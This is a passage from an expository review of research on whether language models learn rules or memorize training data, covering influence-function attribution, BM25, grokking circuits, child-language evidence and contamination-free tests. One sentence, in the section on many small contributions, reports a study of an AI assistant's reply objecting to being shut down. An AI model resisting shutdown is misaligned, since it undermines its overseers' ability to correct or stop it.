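*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, an October 2026 study from Yale University, uses attribution to investigate what indirect evidence a model learns from, a question linguists also ask about children. A removal experiment that deletes only direct evidence can't identify what else the model learned from. Misra and Mahowald had guessed which other sentences helped, but the Yale team used influence functions to find them, then deleted them and retrained the model.

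They trained five transformers with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting values. The tests covered 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. For each phenomenon, the procedure was as follows:

1. Measure the model's preference on several hundred minimal pairs.
2. Calculate the influence of every training sentence on that preference.
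3. Set aside the direct evidence, using the filters that Patil, Jumelet and colleagues had written for filtered corpus training.
4. Delete the 60,000 most influential sentences that remain, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.
5. Train a new model from the same starting values and test it on other minimal pairs.

An influence function needs a behavior that changes smoothly, but a model's answer to a minimal pair is either right or wrong. The team therefore used the margin *m*, which is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and calculated

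log(1 + e^(−*m*))

This value is 0.69 when the model has no preference and falls to 0.05 when *m* is 3. The average over the pairs depends most on those that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

For one comparison, the team deleted 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. For another, they deleted the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. The table shows average accuracy for 6 of the 15 phenomena.

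| Minimal pair (ungrammatical version second) | Nothing deleted | Random sentences | Word overlap | Influential indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress crumples / The dresses crumples | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| this mouse / this mice | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Tara thinks that she sounded ... / that herself sounded ... | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 82.7 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
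| Only Bill would ever complain / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / who criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the deleted sentences weren't just generally useful for learning English.

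The largest drops are the hardest to interpret. A model that knows nothing about a construction and has no other cue should score about 50 percent. In the five phenomena with the largest drops, accuracy ended below that, at 3.7 percent in one case. These models had come to prefer the wrong sentence, so the deletion must have changed some other preference, not just removed knowledge of the grammar. The Yale team also suspects that some deletions only shifted preferences about the wording of the test sentences, which come from templates. The results are more convincing for the seven phenomena that the models had learned well, with original scores above 85 percent. There, the extra drop was between 3.2 and 11.7 points.

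### How much of the evidence was direct

The Yale team also ranked all the sentences, including the direct evidence. Direct evidence never made up more than 34.1 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and its median share was 5.7 percent. This suggests that most of the support for a grammatical preference comes from sentences that aren't examples of the construction.

But for 10 of the 15 phenomena, the whole corpus contained fewer than 60,000 direct examples, too few to fill the list even if they had all ranked at the top. For "this mouse", only about 0.5 percent of the sentences in the corpus were direct evidence, enough to make up at most 19 percent of the list. Direct evidence was also much more common near the top of the list. It made up 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences for "There aren't many lights darkening", and about two-thirds or more for three other phenomena.

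Some of the indirect evidence was arguably direct. The filter for phrases like "this mouse" removed them only if the noun was on a list of 450 nouns from the test. "Those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence, although it is the same construction with a different noun. The filters for two other phenomena used similar word lists. The team didn't check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so nobody knows how many such sentences it contained.

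Other sentences provided indirect evidence by sharing only part of the test sentence's structure. One test sentence, "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", requires the learner to connect "themselves" with "patients" rather than with the nearer noun "couch". One influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where comparison was possible, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but its vocabulary was only slightly more similar to that of the test sentences.

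Empiricists could use such a list to name the sentences that might give children indirect evidence and count them in speech to children. The list still wouldn't explain how a learner gets from those sentences to the rule, which is what Lasnik and Uriagereka asked for. The study also used Wikipedia rather than speech to children, and questions like those put to Jabba weren't among the 15 phenomena.

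The team also left the direct evidence in the training data when they deleted the indirect evidence. The experiment therefore shows that indirect evidence helps even when direct evidence is available, but it doesn't measure how much a model can learn from indirect evidence alone. Measuring that would require training every model without the direct evidence, and half of them without the indirect evidence too. For five phenomena, the team tried deleting 60,000 direct examples instead, and accuracy fell less than when they deleted the same number of indirect ones. But they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so this comparison doesn't show that direct evidence matters less.

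### Whether the influential examples are the right ones

*Under the Influence*, a November 2026 study from the IT University of Copenhagen, tested influence functions on cases where the researchers had good reason to think they knew the source of the behavior. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed one property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. If the full model learned to answer those items from the deleted sentences, a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

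The share of the ten most influential sentences that had the property in question varied widely. It reached 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", 51 percent for islands and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, and 30 percent for reflexives. For facts, it reached 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in the other.

Many of the remaining sentences were relevant in some other way. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In one test on facts, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These may have made the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. So the method isn't necessarily wrong when it picks a sentence without the property.

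The researchers trained only one pair of models for each amount of data, so some items probably changed from right to wrong by chance rather than because of the deletion. To get these figures, they ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the right answer than a wrong one, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone wasn't enough for reflexives and negatives.

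### When word matching does better

BM25, which uses no information from the model, found the reflexives perfectly in the Copenhagen study. The two sentences in each pair differed only in a word like "himself", so matching that word was enough. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on the facts, "there" sentences and negatives.

Chang and colleagues had found the opposite for facts. They asked their 8-billion-parameter model for facts such as the country a college is in, then looked for passages that stated the answer. BM25 placed such a passage in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, and TrackStar for 51.5 percent. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

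A passage that states a fact doesn't always change the model's answer much. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, TrackStar's top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other results were plainly noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an announcement for a comedy podcast. The test with one more training step also favors TrackStar, because it measures almost exactly what an influence function estimates. The test doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never seen the passage.

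In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues investigated why such comparisons conflict. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. EK-FAC ranked 70 percent of those documents where it should have when one document taught each fact, but only 45 percent when 50 did. For TRAK, a related method, the share fell from about 90 percent to below 10. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions made both methods worse. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents.

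The usual loss is part of the problem. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the gradient of its loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. When the model predicts a token with 99 percent confidence, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size. As the model learns a fact better, the words that state the fact therefore contribute less to a document's score, while the rest of the document adds noise. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and, in some tests, scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. On an existing benchmark of real facts, they deleted the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 30 percent with the usual scores and by 46 percent with both changes.

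BM25 is therefore good for finding documents that state an answer, especially if the question contains a rare name. It is less useful for finding what a general ability depends on. In the Yale study, deleting the sentences with the most word overlap usually made no more difference than deleting random ones. BM25 also ignores word order, but Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

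### Many small contributions

Attribution methods often find no small group of training examples that accounts for a behavior. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many sequences, and took this as a sign that their models' typical behavior didn't come from memorizing a handful of texts. Learning a rule from many examples would produce this pattern, but so would memorizing a fact from thousands of copies, or an attribution method that wrongly assigned influence to irrelevant texts.

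Ruis and colleagues' results show that the spread of influence across training examples is a poor guide to whether a model generalized. In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning depended on general procedures and factual answers depended on a few sources. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but also say that the difference may be noise.

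Retraining can help decide between these explanations. If deleting the most influential examples does much more damage than deleting similar random ones, as in the Yale study, the method has found examples that matter. To separate a memorized fact from a rule, researchers can delete every text that states the answer but keep the examples of the procedure. A model that memorized the answer should lose it, while one that learned the procedure should still work it out.

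A deletion that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that made four models more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data, about the same share as the Yale team deleted, so the size of the change doesn't obviously explain the different results. The results may differ because these models had already learned how to decline a question in pretraining, whereas the Yale team trained from scratch. Replacing the responses in the same examples with refusals had a strong effect, but this adds new evidence to the training data, so it doesn't show that the original examples caused the behavior.

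Deleting training documents can also fail because whole documents are the wrong unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model that produced toxic text. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. When the researchers instead penalized the model during training for learning particular influential words and their neighbors, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The document scores had combined the influence of the relevant passages with that of common words and odd tokens in harmless text.

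Retraining also takes by far the most computation. In the Yale study, calculating the influence scores took 190 GPU-hours, while training the models took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs. Each of those models was tiny by current standards. For a large commercial model, researchers would have to run the deletions on smaller models and assume that the large one depends on similar data. The Yale team cites Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that training data affected small and large models in correlated ways. But Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts change with model size. They looked at a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science fiction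 scene in which a lonely computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

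## Signs that a learner is using a rule

Searches, removal experiments and attribution all start from the training data. Researchers can also look for the rule itself in a learner's output or, if the learner is a neural network, in its inner workings.

### Wugs and tasses

Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed children a drawing of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and said, "There are two ...", leaving them to finish the sentence. A child may have memorized "witches", but one who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch" must be applying something more general.

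The children were between four and seven, and 91 percent of them said "wugs". The same percentage knew that the plural of "glass" is "glasses", but only 36 percent said "tasses" as the plural of the invented word "tass". Most of the others left the word unchanged and said "two tass". The past tense showed the same pattern, with 73 percent correct on "melted" and 33 percent on the invented "motted".

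So the children had a narrower rule than adults have. They could add an *s* or *z* sound to a new word, but most couldn't yet add the extra syllable in "tasses". Their correct use of "glasses" would have hidden this, because they apparently knew it as a separate word.

A child can get "wugs" right by knowing only that plurals end in some hissing sound, because English doesn't allow an *s* sound straight after a *g*. Berko therefore included words like "lun", because English allows either an *s* or a *z* sound after an *n*. The children got 86 percent of those right, and when they were wrong, they left the word unchanged rather than adding the wrong sound.

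Researchers can give language models the same kind of test, though not with "wug", which has since appeared in countless textbooks.

### What free combination looks like

Two-year-olds are hard to test like this, so researchers have also looked for rules in recordings of everyday speech. Much of the debate concerns "a" and "the". A child who has the adult rule and learns "a dog" can also say "the dog", while a child who repeats stored phrases may know only one of them. Researchers usually measure overlap, which is the share of nouns used with both words among all the nouns a speaker uses with at least one. Overlap in young children's speech is only 20 to 40 percent, which some psychologists took as a sign that the children were repeating stored phrases.

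Charles Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, pointed out that in the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed English by writers who certainly had the rule, only 25 percent of the nouns that occur with "a" or "the" occur with both. This overlap is low because most nouns are rare in any sample, and a noun that occurs once can't occur with both words.

We can calculate how much overlap a speaker with the rule should show by assuming that the speaker chooses the noun and the word before it independently in each of the *S* phrases in a sample. A particular noun has probability *p*, and the *i*th of the two words that can come before it has probability *d*ᵢ.

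- The noun never occurs if every phrase contains some other noun. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*S*.
- The noun occurs with no word but the *i*th if every phrase contains either another noun, which has probability 1 − *p*, or this noun with the *i*th word, which has probability *d*ᵢ*p*. The chance of this is (*d*ᵢ*p* + 1 − *p*)^*S*. That figure still includes samples in which the noun never occurs, so their probability has to come off.
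- In all remaining samples, the noun occurs with both words.

The chance that the noun occurs with both is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*S* − Σᵢ [(*d*ᵢ*p* + 1 − *p*)^*S* − (1 − *p*)^*S*]

We should expect low overlap between the nouns that occur with "the" and those that occur with "a", even from a speaker who combines the words freely. If such a speaker uses "the" 60 percent of the time and "a" 40 percent, a noun that makes up 1 percent of all nouns will be missing from a sample of 100 phrases with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37. It will occur only with "the" with probability 0.996^100 − 0.37, or 0.30, and only with "a" with probability 0.994^100 − 0.37, or 0.18. The probability that it occurs with both is therefore 0.15, or about 23 percent if we count only samples in which the noun occurs.

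Yang averaged this chance over all the nouns in a sample, assuming that a noun's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. For comparison, he simulated a child who only repeats phrases from 1.1 million utterances that adults had said to children. He also analyzed the signs of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee taught American Sign Language. Nim combined signs like "more" and "give" with signs for food and other things.

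| Speaker | Phrases | Expected overlap with free combination | Actual overlap | Overlap from repeating stored phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi | 884 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Adam | 3,729 | 33.7% | 32.3% | 27.5% |
| Nina | 4,542 | 45.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Brown Corpus | 20,650 | 26.5% | 25.2% | |
| Nim, "more" or "give" first | 1,215 | 88.0% | 44.8% | |
| Nim, verb before "me" or "Nim" | 800 | 99.9% | 78.6% | |

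The children's overlap was close to the prediction for free combination and well above the prediction for stored phrases. Nim's overlap was higher than most of the children's, but he used so few signs so often that free combination would have produced much more overlap in all eight of his sign patterns. This shows that he didn't combine signs independently, but it doesn't fully establish why. A signer who had a rule but strongly preferred to use "more" for some things and "give" for others would also have less overlap than predicted.

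### Two replies about the children

Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) answered an earlier version of Yang's analysis in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?* They argued that printed English is a poor comparison, because adults use many rare nouns that children don't know. In their own recordings, caregivers' overlap was 73 percent for the nouns the children used early on and 38 percent for the rest. They also objected that some of Yang's recordings continued past a child's fifth birthday, when no current theory predicts a difference from adults.

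In his published paper, Yang partly addresses the second objection by also analyzing the first 100, 300 and 500 phrases from each child. These samples fit the prediction too. But he pooled the phrases of six children, so if one child said only "a dog" and another said only "the dog", the pooled sample would show overlap that neither child's speech had.

Pine and colleagues compared 12 British children with their caregivers on the same nouns, using the same number of phrases for each noun. In the earliest phase, the children's overlap was 34 percent and the caregivers' 49. On a fixed set of nouns, the children's overlap later rose from 37 to 50 percent while the caregivers' stayed at 51. Repetition may explain some of the early gap. A toddler who says "the train" five times in a row adds five phrases to the count, whereas the researchers drew the caregivers' phrases at random from a larger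 pool. But the rise on the same nouns suggests that the children were still learning.

They also describe a learner between the two that Yang compared. A child might have one pattern for naming things, "That's a ...", and another for saying where they are, "On the ...". Since the same nouns fit both patterns, this child could show considerable overlap without knowing that "a" and "the" belong to the same class. Yang's results are good evidence against pure repetition, but they don't rule out a child like this.

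In *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech* (2017), Meylan, Frank and colleagues built a statistical model that separately estimates how much a child relies on particular phrases the child has heard and how far the child treats all nouns alike. For 16 of 27 children, the recordings were too sparse to give usable estimates. The clearest result came from a child whose family recorded nearly 70 percent of his waking hours between 9 and 25 months. He hardly generalized at first, but began to do so rapidly at around 24 months. Three other children showed weaker signs of an increase, and several older ones seemed to generalize less over time, perhaps because they had been overgeneralizing. If most children develop like the first child, many of the older recordings start too late to capture the change.

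### New combinations

A child who says "the pineapple" may be repeating a phrase heard when nobody was recording. To address this problem, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues trained a small transformer on parents' speech to 64 children (*Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, 2024). They then blanked out "a" or "the" in the children's own sentences and had the model fill the gap. Some of the resulting determiner–noun pairs appeared nowhere in the model's training data.

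On average, the children first used both "a" and "the" with each of two nouns at about 30 months, roughly nine months after they first used either word. The model reached the same standard when trained on speech to children up to about that age. Its new word pairs are weak evidence of a rule by themselves, since a program that picked "a" or "the" at random would also produce new pairs. The model also had clues from the rest of the sentence, and Alhama and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to put "the" after "give me", whatever noun came next.

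For models that write freely, researchers measure novelty as the share of the text's n-grams that don't occur in the training data. This share depends heavily on the length of the n-grams, since almost every word in a news story occurs in the training data but almost no run of 20 words does, whoever wrote it. So novelty, like overlap, needs a comparison. The 2024 study that introduced Rusty-DAWG, a tool for searching a corpus for n-grams of any length, compared text from the Pythia models with human writing. The models' n-grams were new more often than the human writers' up to four tokens, but less often beyond that, which suggests that the models reused longer phrases more than people do. Larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones.

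High novelty doesn't show that a model used a rule, because a string of random words would score highest. A model can also copy content while changing the wording. If it had trained on the question about Janet's ducks, it might produce a paraphrase with the same story, numbers and answer.

### From a table to an algorithm

Researchers can sometimes read the rule directly from a small network. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a 113-hour clock. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

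The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking", which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the parameters how the trained network adds *a* and *b*:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle. For *a*, the angle is 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number.
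2. It adds the two angles, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.
4. It repeats this for five values of *k* and adds up the scores.

The fourth step matters because, with a single *k*, the best wrong answers score 0.998, barely less than the right one. Different wrong answers come close for each value of *k*, so adding the scores gives the right answer a clearly higher total.

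The team then tested whether the network depended on this algorithm. When they deleted the five frequencies (the values of *k*) from its output, its performance fell to chance, but its predictions improved when they deleted everything else. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with values calculated from simple formulas, and accuracy didn't change.

Knowing the network's algorithm made it possible to measure how far it had developed at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied more and more on the algorithm for the training sums, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only later, when the network lost the memorized answers. A network can therefore contain much of a rule and still fail the tests for it.

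Training penalized large parameters, and the algorithm needed smaller ones than the stored table did. The network never generalized without this penalty or something similar. When the training data contained enough of the sums, the network generalized without a delay.

### What researchers have found in larger models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for similar delays in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and remained so. The model memorized different groups of text at different times, and its accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. After the model memorized a text, the parts of the network that processed it became more like those used for other texts, which suggests that the model was finding shared structure.

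This is weaker evidence than finding a circuit. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, which partly guaranteed a sharp rise in accuracy within each group. The model also saw most texts only about once, and could have a low loss on a text before training on it. Li and colleagues concede that such cases might count as generalization.

Addition in large language models seems less systematic than modular addition in a small model. Nikankin and colleagues have argued that large models add with a "bag of heuristics", many small groups of neurons that each respond to a particular pattern in the numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites supporting evidence that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols and sometimes treated A + B differently from B + A. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents causal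 evidence from a range of models that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of an answer, which is a more systematic method than a collection of unrelated heuristics.

The two findings may both be right, since a group of neurons that produces the tens digit could itself consist of heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which checks whether a model uses the same neurons for "3 + 4", "three plus four" and a line of code that adds the two numbers. The researchers keep only the neurons that the formats share, to see whether they are enough to solve the problem, and then disable them, to see whether the model needs them. They also copy the neurons' activity from a problem the model solved into one it failed in another format. If that corrects the answer, the model had the necessary neurons but hadn't activated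 them properly.

### Switching between patterns and rules

A model may also use a rule at one point in its training and stop using it shortly afterwards. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt contained film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise was marked "Negative". The model then had to label a new review, and could either follow the swapped labels or use their usual meaning. During pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between the two, although on one set of film reviews the small models consistently used the usual meaning.

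In another test, the answers in the prompt counted upward: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. The next problem was 68 − 60. The model could continue the count and answer 4, or do the subtraction and answer 8. The largest Olmo 3 model was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable, so the model hadn't become worse in general. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so scoring answers as right or wrong didn't cause them. One more training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. The researchers think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the latest training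 data can determine which dominates.

A model that marks an unfamiliar, favorable review as positive has generalized in the ordinary sense, even though the usual labels are called "memorized patterns". It has only failed to learn the new rule in the prompt. The subtraction test is a clearer case of a shallow pattern replacing a calculation. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on a similar one, so researchers who find that a model follows a rule should be careful about assuming that it does so on other tasks or that a later version will.

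### Why circuits are better evidence for narrow tasks

The evidence for modular addition is strong because the task is small and exact. Researchers know what a correct algorithm has to do, they can test the network on every possible sum, and disabling the algorithm removes the ability. A network that uses the algorithm to get unseen sums right can't be looking them up. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that other training settings produce different circuits for the same task, so finding a circuit in one network doesn't prove that another uses it.

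Researchers have also found circuits for narrow tasks in commercial models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compares the number of characters written so far with the length of the line to tell when the line is about to end. But there is no agreed algorithm for repairing a Django bug that researchers could look for inside GPT-5.2, and they could not test every possible bug. Nanda and colleagues note that even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work to analyze.

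A broad ability may also have no single circuit. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel. If several combinations of mechanisms can do a task, disabling one combination may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it. A model may also contain a sound procedure that less reliable mechanisms override. Queloz and Beckmann therefore credit a model with understanding only if the circuit is sound, the model reliably uses it when it applies, and the circuit controls the output. For an ability as broad as programming, researchers would have to show this for a great many circuits, so in practice they mostly test the model on new problems.

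## Problems that did not exist when the model was trained

A model can't have copied the answer to a question that nobody had written when its training ended. Outsiders who use such questions don't have to search the training data or guess what is in it. But older text may still contain a semantic duplicate of the question, the same procedure applied to other content, or indirect evidence of the answer. How much a correct answer proves depends on which of these the test excludes.

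### New questions and private ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year for the world's best high school mathematicians. Each is worth seven points and requires a written proof, so guessing doesn't help. Scientific American reported that an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the 2025 problems without internet access or tools, scoring 35 of 42 points.

The model could still have trained on older problems that can be solved with the same trick. Spiesberger and colleagues found likely semantic duplicates of most of the CodeForces contest problems they checked, and problem writers can produce such duplicates without knowing it.

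Cutoff dates can also mislead, because developers usually give the date the pretraining text ends, while post-training happens later and may use newer questions. A model with a search tool can read solutions posted after its training, although the Olympiad run avoided this problem.

New questions are also scarce. If the six problems were a random sample of Olympiad problems, a score of five out of six would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36 to over 99 percent. The result shows that the model can solve some problems it has never seen, but gives only a very rough estimate of how many. With a longer series of questions, researchers can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff. A lower score on the newer questions suggests that the model memorized some older answers, but the newer questions may also be harder.

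A problem older than the model can also be used as a test if its author has kept it private. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, ten research problems from their unpublished work, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist withdrew a claim to a sixth solution but still thought that an internal model had probably solved at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. Such problems are less likely than contest problems to have a close duplicate, though an older paper may prove a key step for another purpose.

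Private questions tend to leak as people use them, because anyone who sends one to a company's model gives the company a copy. Even if the company never trains on the questions, it can release whichever version of its model did best if it keeps learning its models' scores on a private test, and the scores will then be too high. A test may also be only partly private. SWE-bench Verified's tests were hidden, but its repairs were public, so GPT-5.2 could recite one of the repairs.

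### Changed rules and invented languages

Researchers can also create new problems by changing the rules of a familiar task. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column carries at nine, so 27 + 62 = 100. A model that added in base ten instead would answer 89. But 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases. About 24 percent of random sums of two-digit numbers have the same answer in both, and a model that ignored the new rule would get all of those right. Only the other sums can show whether the model followed the rule, which makes them telltale in Pullum's sense of the word.

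Changing a problem's rules is a good way to expose memorized answers but a poor way to ensure that the training data didn't cover the problem. Many textbooks explain number bases, for example, and a model can add in base nine by converting both numbers to base ten, adding them and converting the result back. A low score is also hard to interpret, because people who understand addition make mistakes in base nine too. Results can also depend on when in training researchers run the test, as Wen and colleagues found with their swapped film-review labels.

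An invented language can have both new words and new rules. Berko applied this idea to single words, such as "wug", and Ghosh and colleagues applied it to whole strings, using artificial grammars. If researchers generate a language at random after a model's training has ended, the training data cannot contain its sentences or paraphrases of them.

If the prompt teaches an invented language through a word list and a grammar, the test measures how well the model applies written instructions, a skill it may have practiced on many real languages. If the language is only English with new words, the model can translate word by word and rely on English grammar. To prevent this, researchers can include a rule unlike any in human languages, such as forming a question by moving the third word to the front.

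### Models that have never heard of computers

Researchers can also use existing problems and train a model only on text written before those problems existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Python is about as new to such a model as an invented language would be, since nobody had built an electronic computer by then.

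They tested a series of these "vintage" models on HumanEval, a Python benchmark, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, but they improved slowly with scale. All of their correct programs were either simple one-liners or small changes to an example.

In the best of these, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model repeated the line of code with one plus sign changed to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the line has only four arithmetic operators. A program that copied the line and randomly replaced one operator with one of four others would have 16 possible edits, and would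 almost certainly make the right one within 100 attempts. One success in 100 attempts would be very weak evidence of understanding, while 50 would be strong evidence.

The vintage models' failures are also ambiguous. Text from before 1931 has to be scanned and transcribed, and models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A vintage model may therefore fail because of transcription errors in its training text rather than a lack of the right evidence.

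In tests, Levine and colleagues found modern knowledge in their own vintage models, even though they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one showed knowledge of some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern text can enter the training data when a document is misdated, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern transcription software can also insert modern facts. In post-training, the team used Claude models to judge talkie's replies and to converse with it, and the smaller version wrote in listicles afterward.

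A filter that missed text from the 1930s and 1940s could also have missed a misdated document from 1995. The earlier leaks can't explain how a model writes Python, so a single programming tutorial would matter more to this experiment than any number of articles about Roosevelt.

One of the two main ways to check a cutoff is to ask the model about historical events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes doing this with 2,344 events. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show that the model knows its history, and correct answers about later events reveal a leak. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, selected the events, so the test favors events that modern models know about and could miss a leak about something obscure.

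The other way is to measure the model's loss on descriptions of events, which should rise after the cutoff. It did for talkie, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, reports that a rise in loss isn't enough to identify a cutoff. On histories compiled later, the loss also rose for models whose training text didn't stop at 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. Later years may just be harder for any model trained mostly on old writing.

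The table lists what the training data could still contain under each of these designs.

| Test | Verbatim copy | Semantic duplicate | Same procedure, other content | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question written after training | No | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Private question | Only if it leaked | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Familiar task with a changed rule | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
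| Newly invented language | No | Only if it imitates a real language | Probably | Yes |
| Python, for a pre-1931 model | Only if the cutoff leaked | Only if the cutoff leaked | A little, such as ciphers and algebra | Yes |

### More combinations than any corpus could hold

Researchers can also argue from numbers that most of the items in a test must have been absent. The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal made an argument of this kind about language models in 2023. Suppose that there are *N* separate skills and that each task requires *k* of them at once. The number of possible combinations is

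*N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!)

With 1,000 skills, there are 499,500 pairs, 166 million sets of three, 41 billion sets of four and 8.25 trillion sets of five. To test one set of five, a tester might ask the model to write a short advertisement for an umbrella that uses irony, rhyme, a statistic, a reply to an objection and a verb in the future perfect.

Six terabytes of English text contain about 10 billion passages of 100 words. If every passage demonstrated a different set of five skills, the text would cover only 0.12 percent of the possible sets. A model that could only reproduce combinations from this training data would fail on more than 99 percent of randomly chosen sets. A model that succeeds on half of them must be combining skills in ways its training data never showed.

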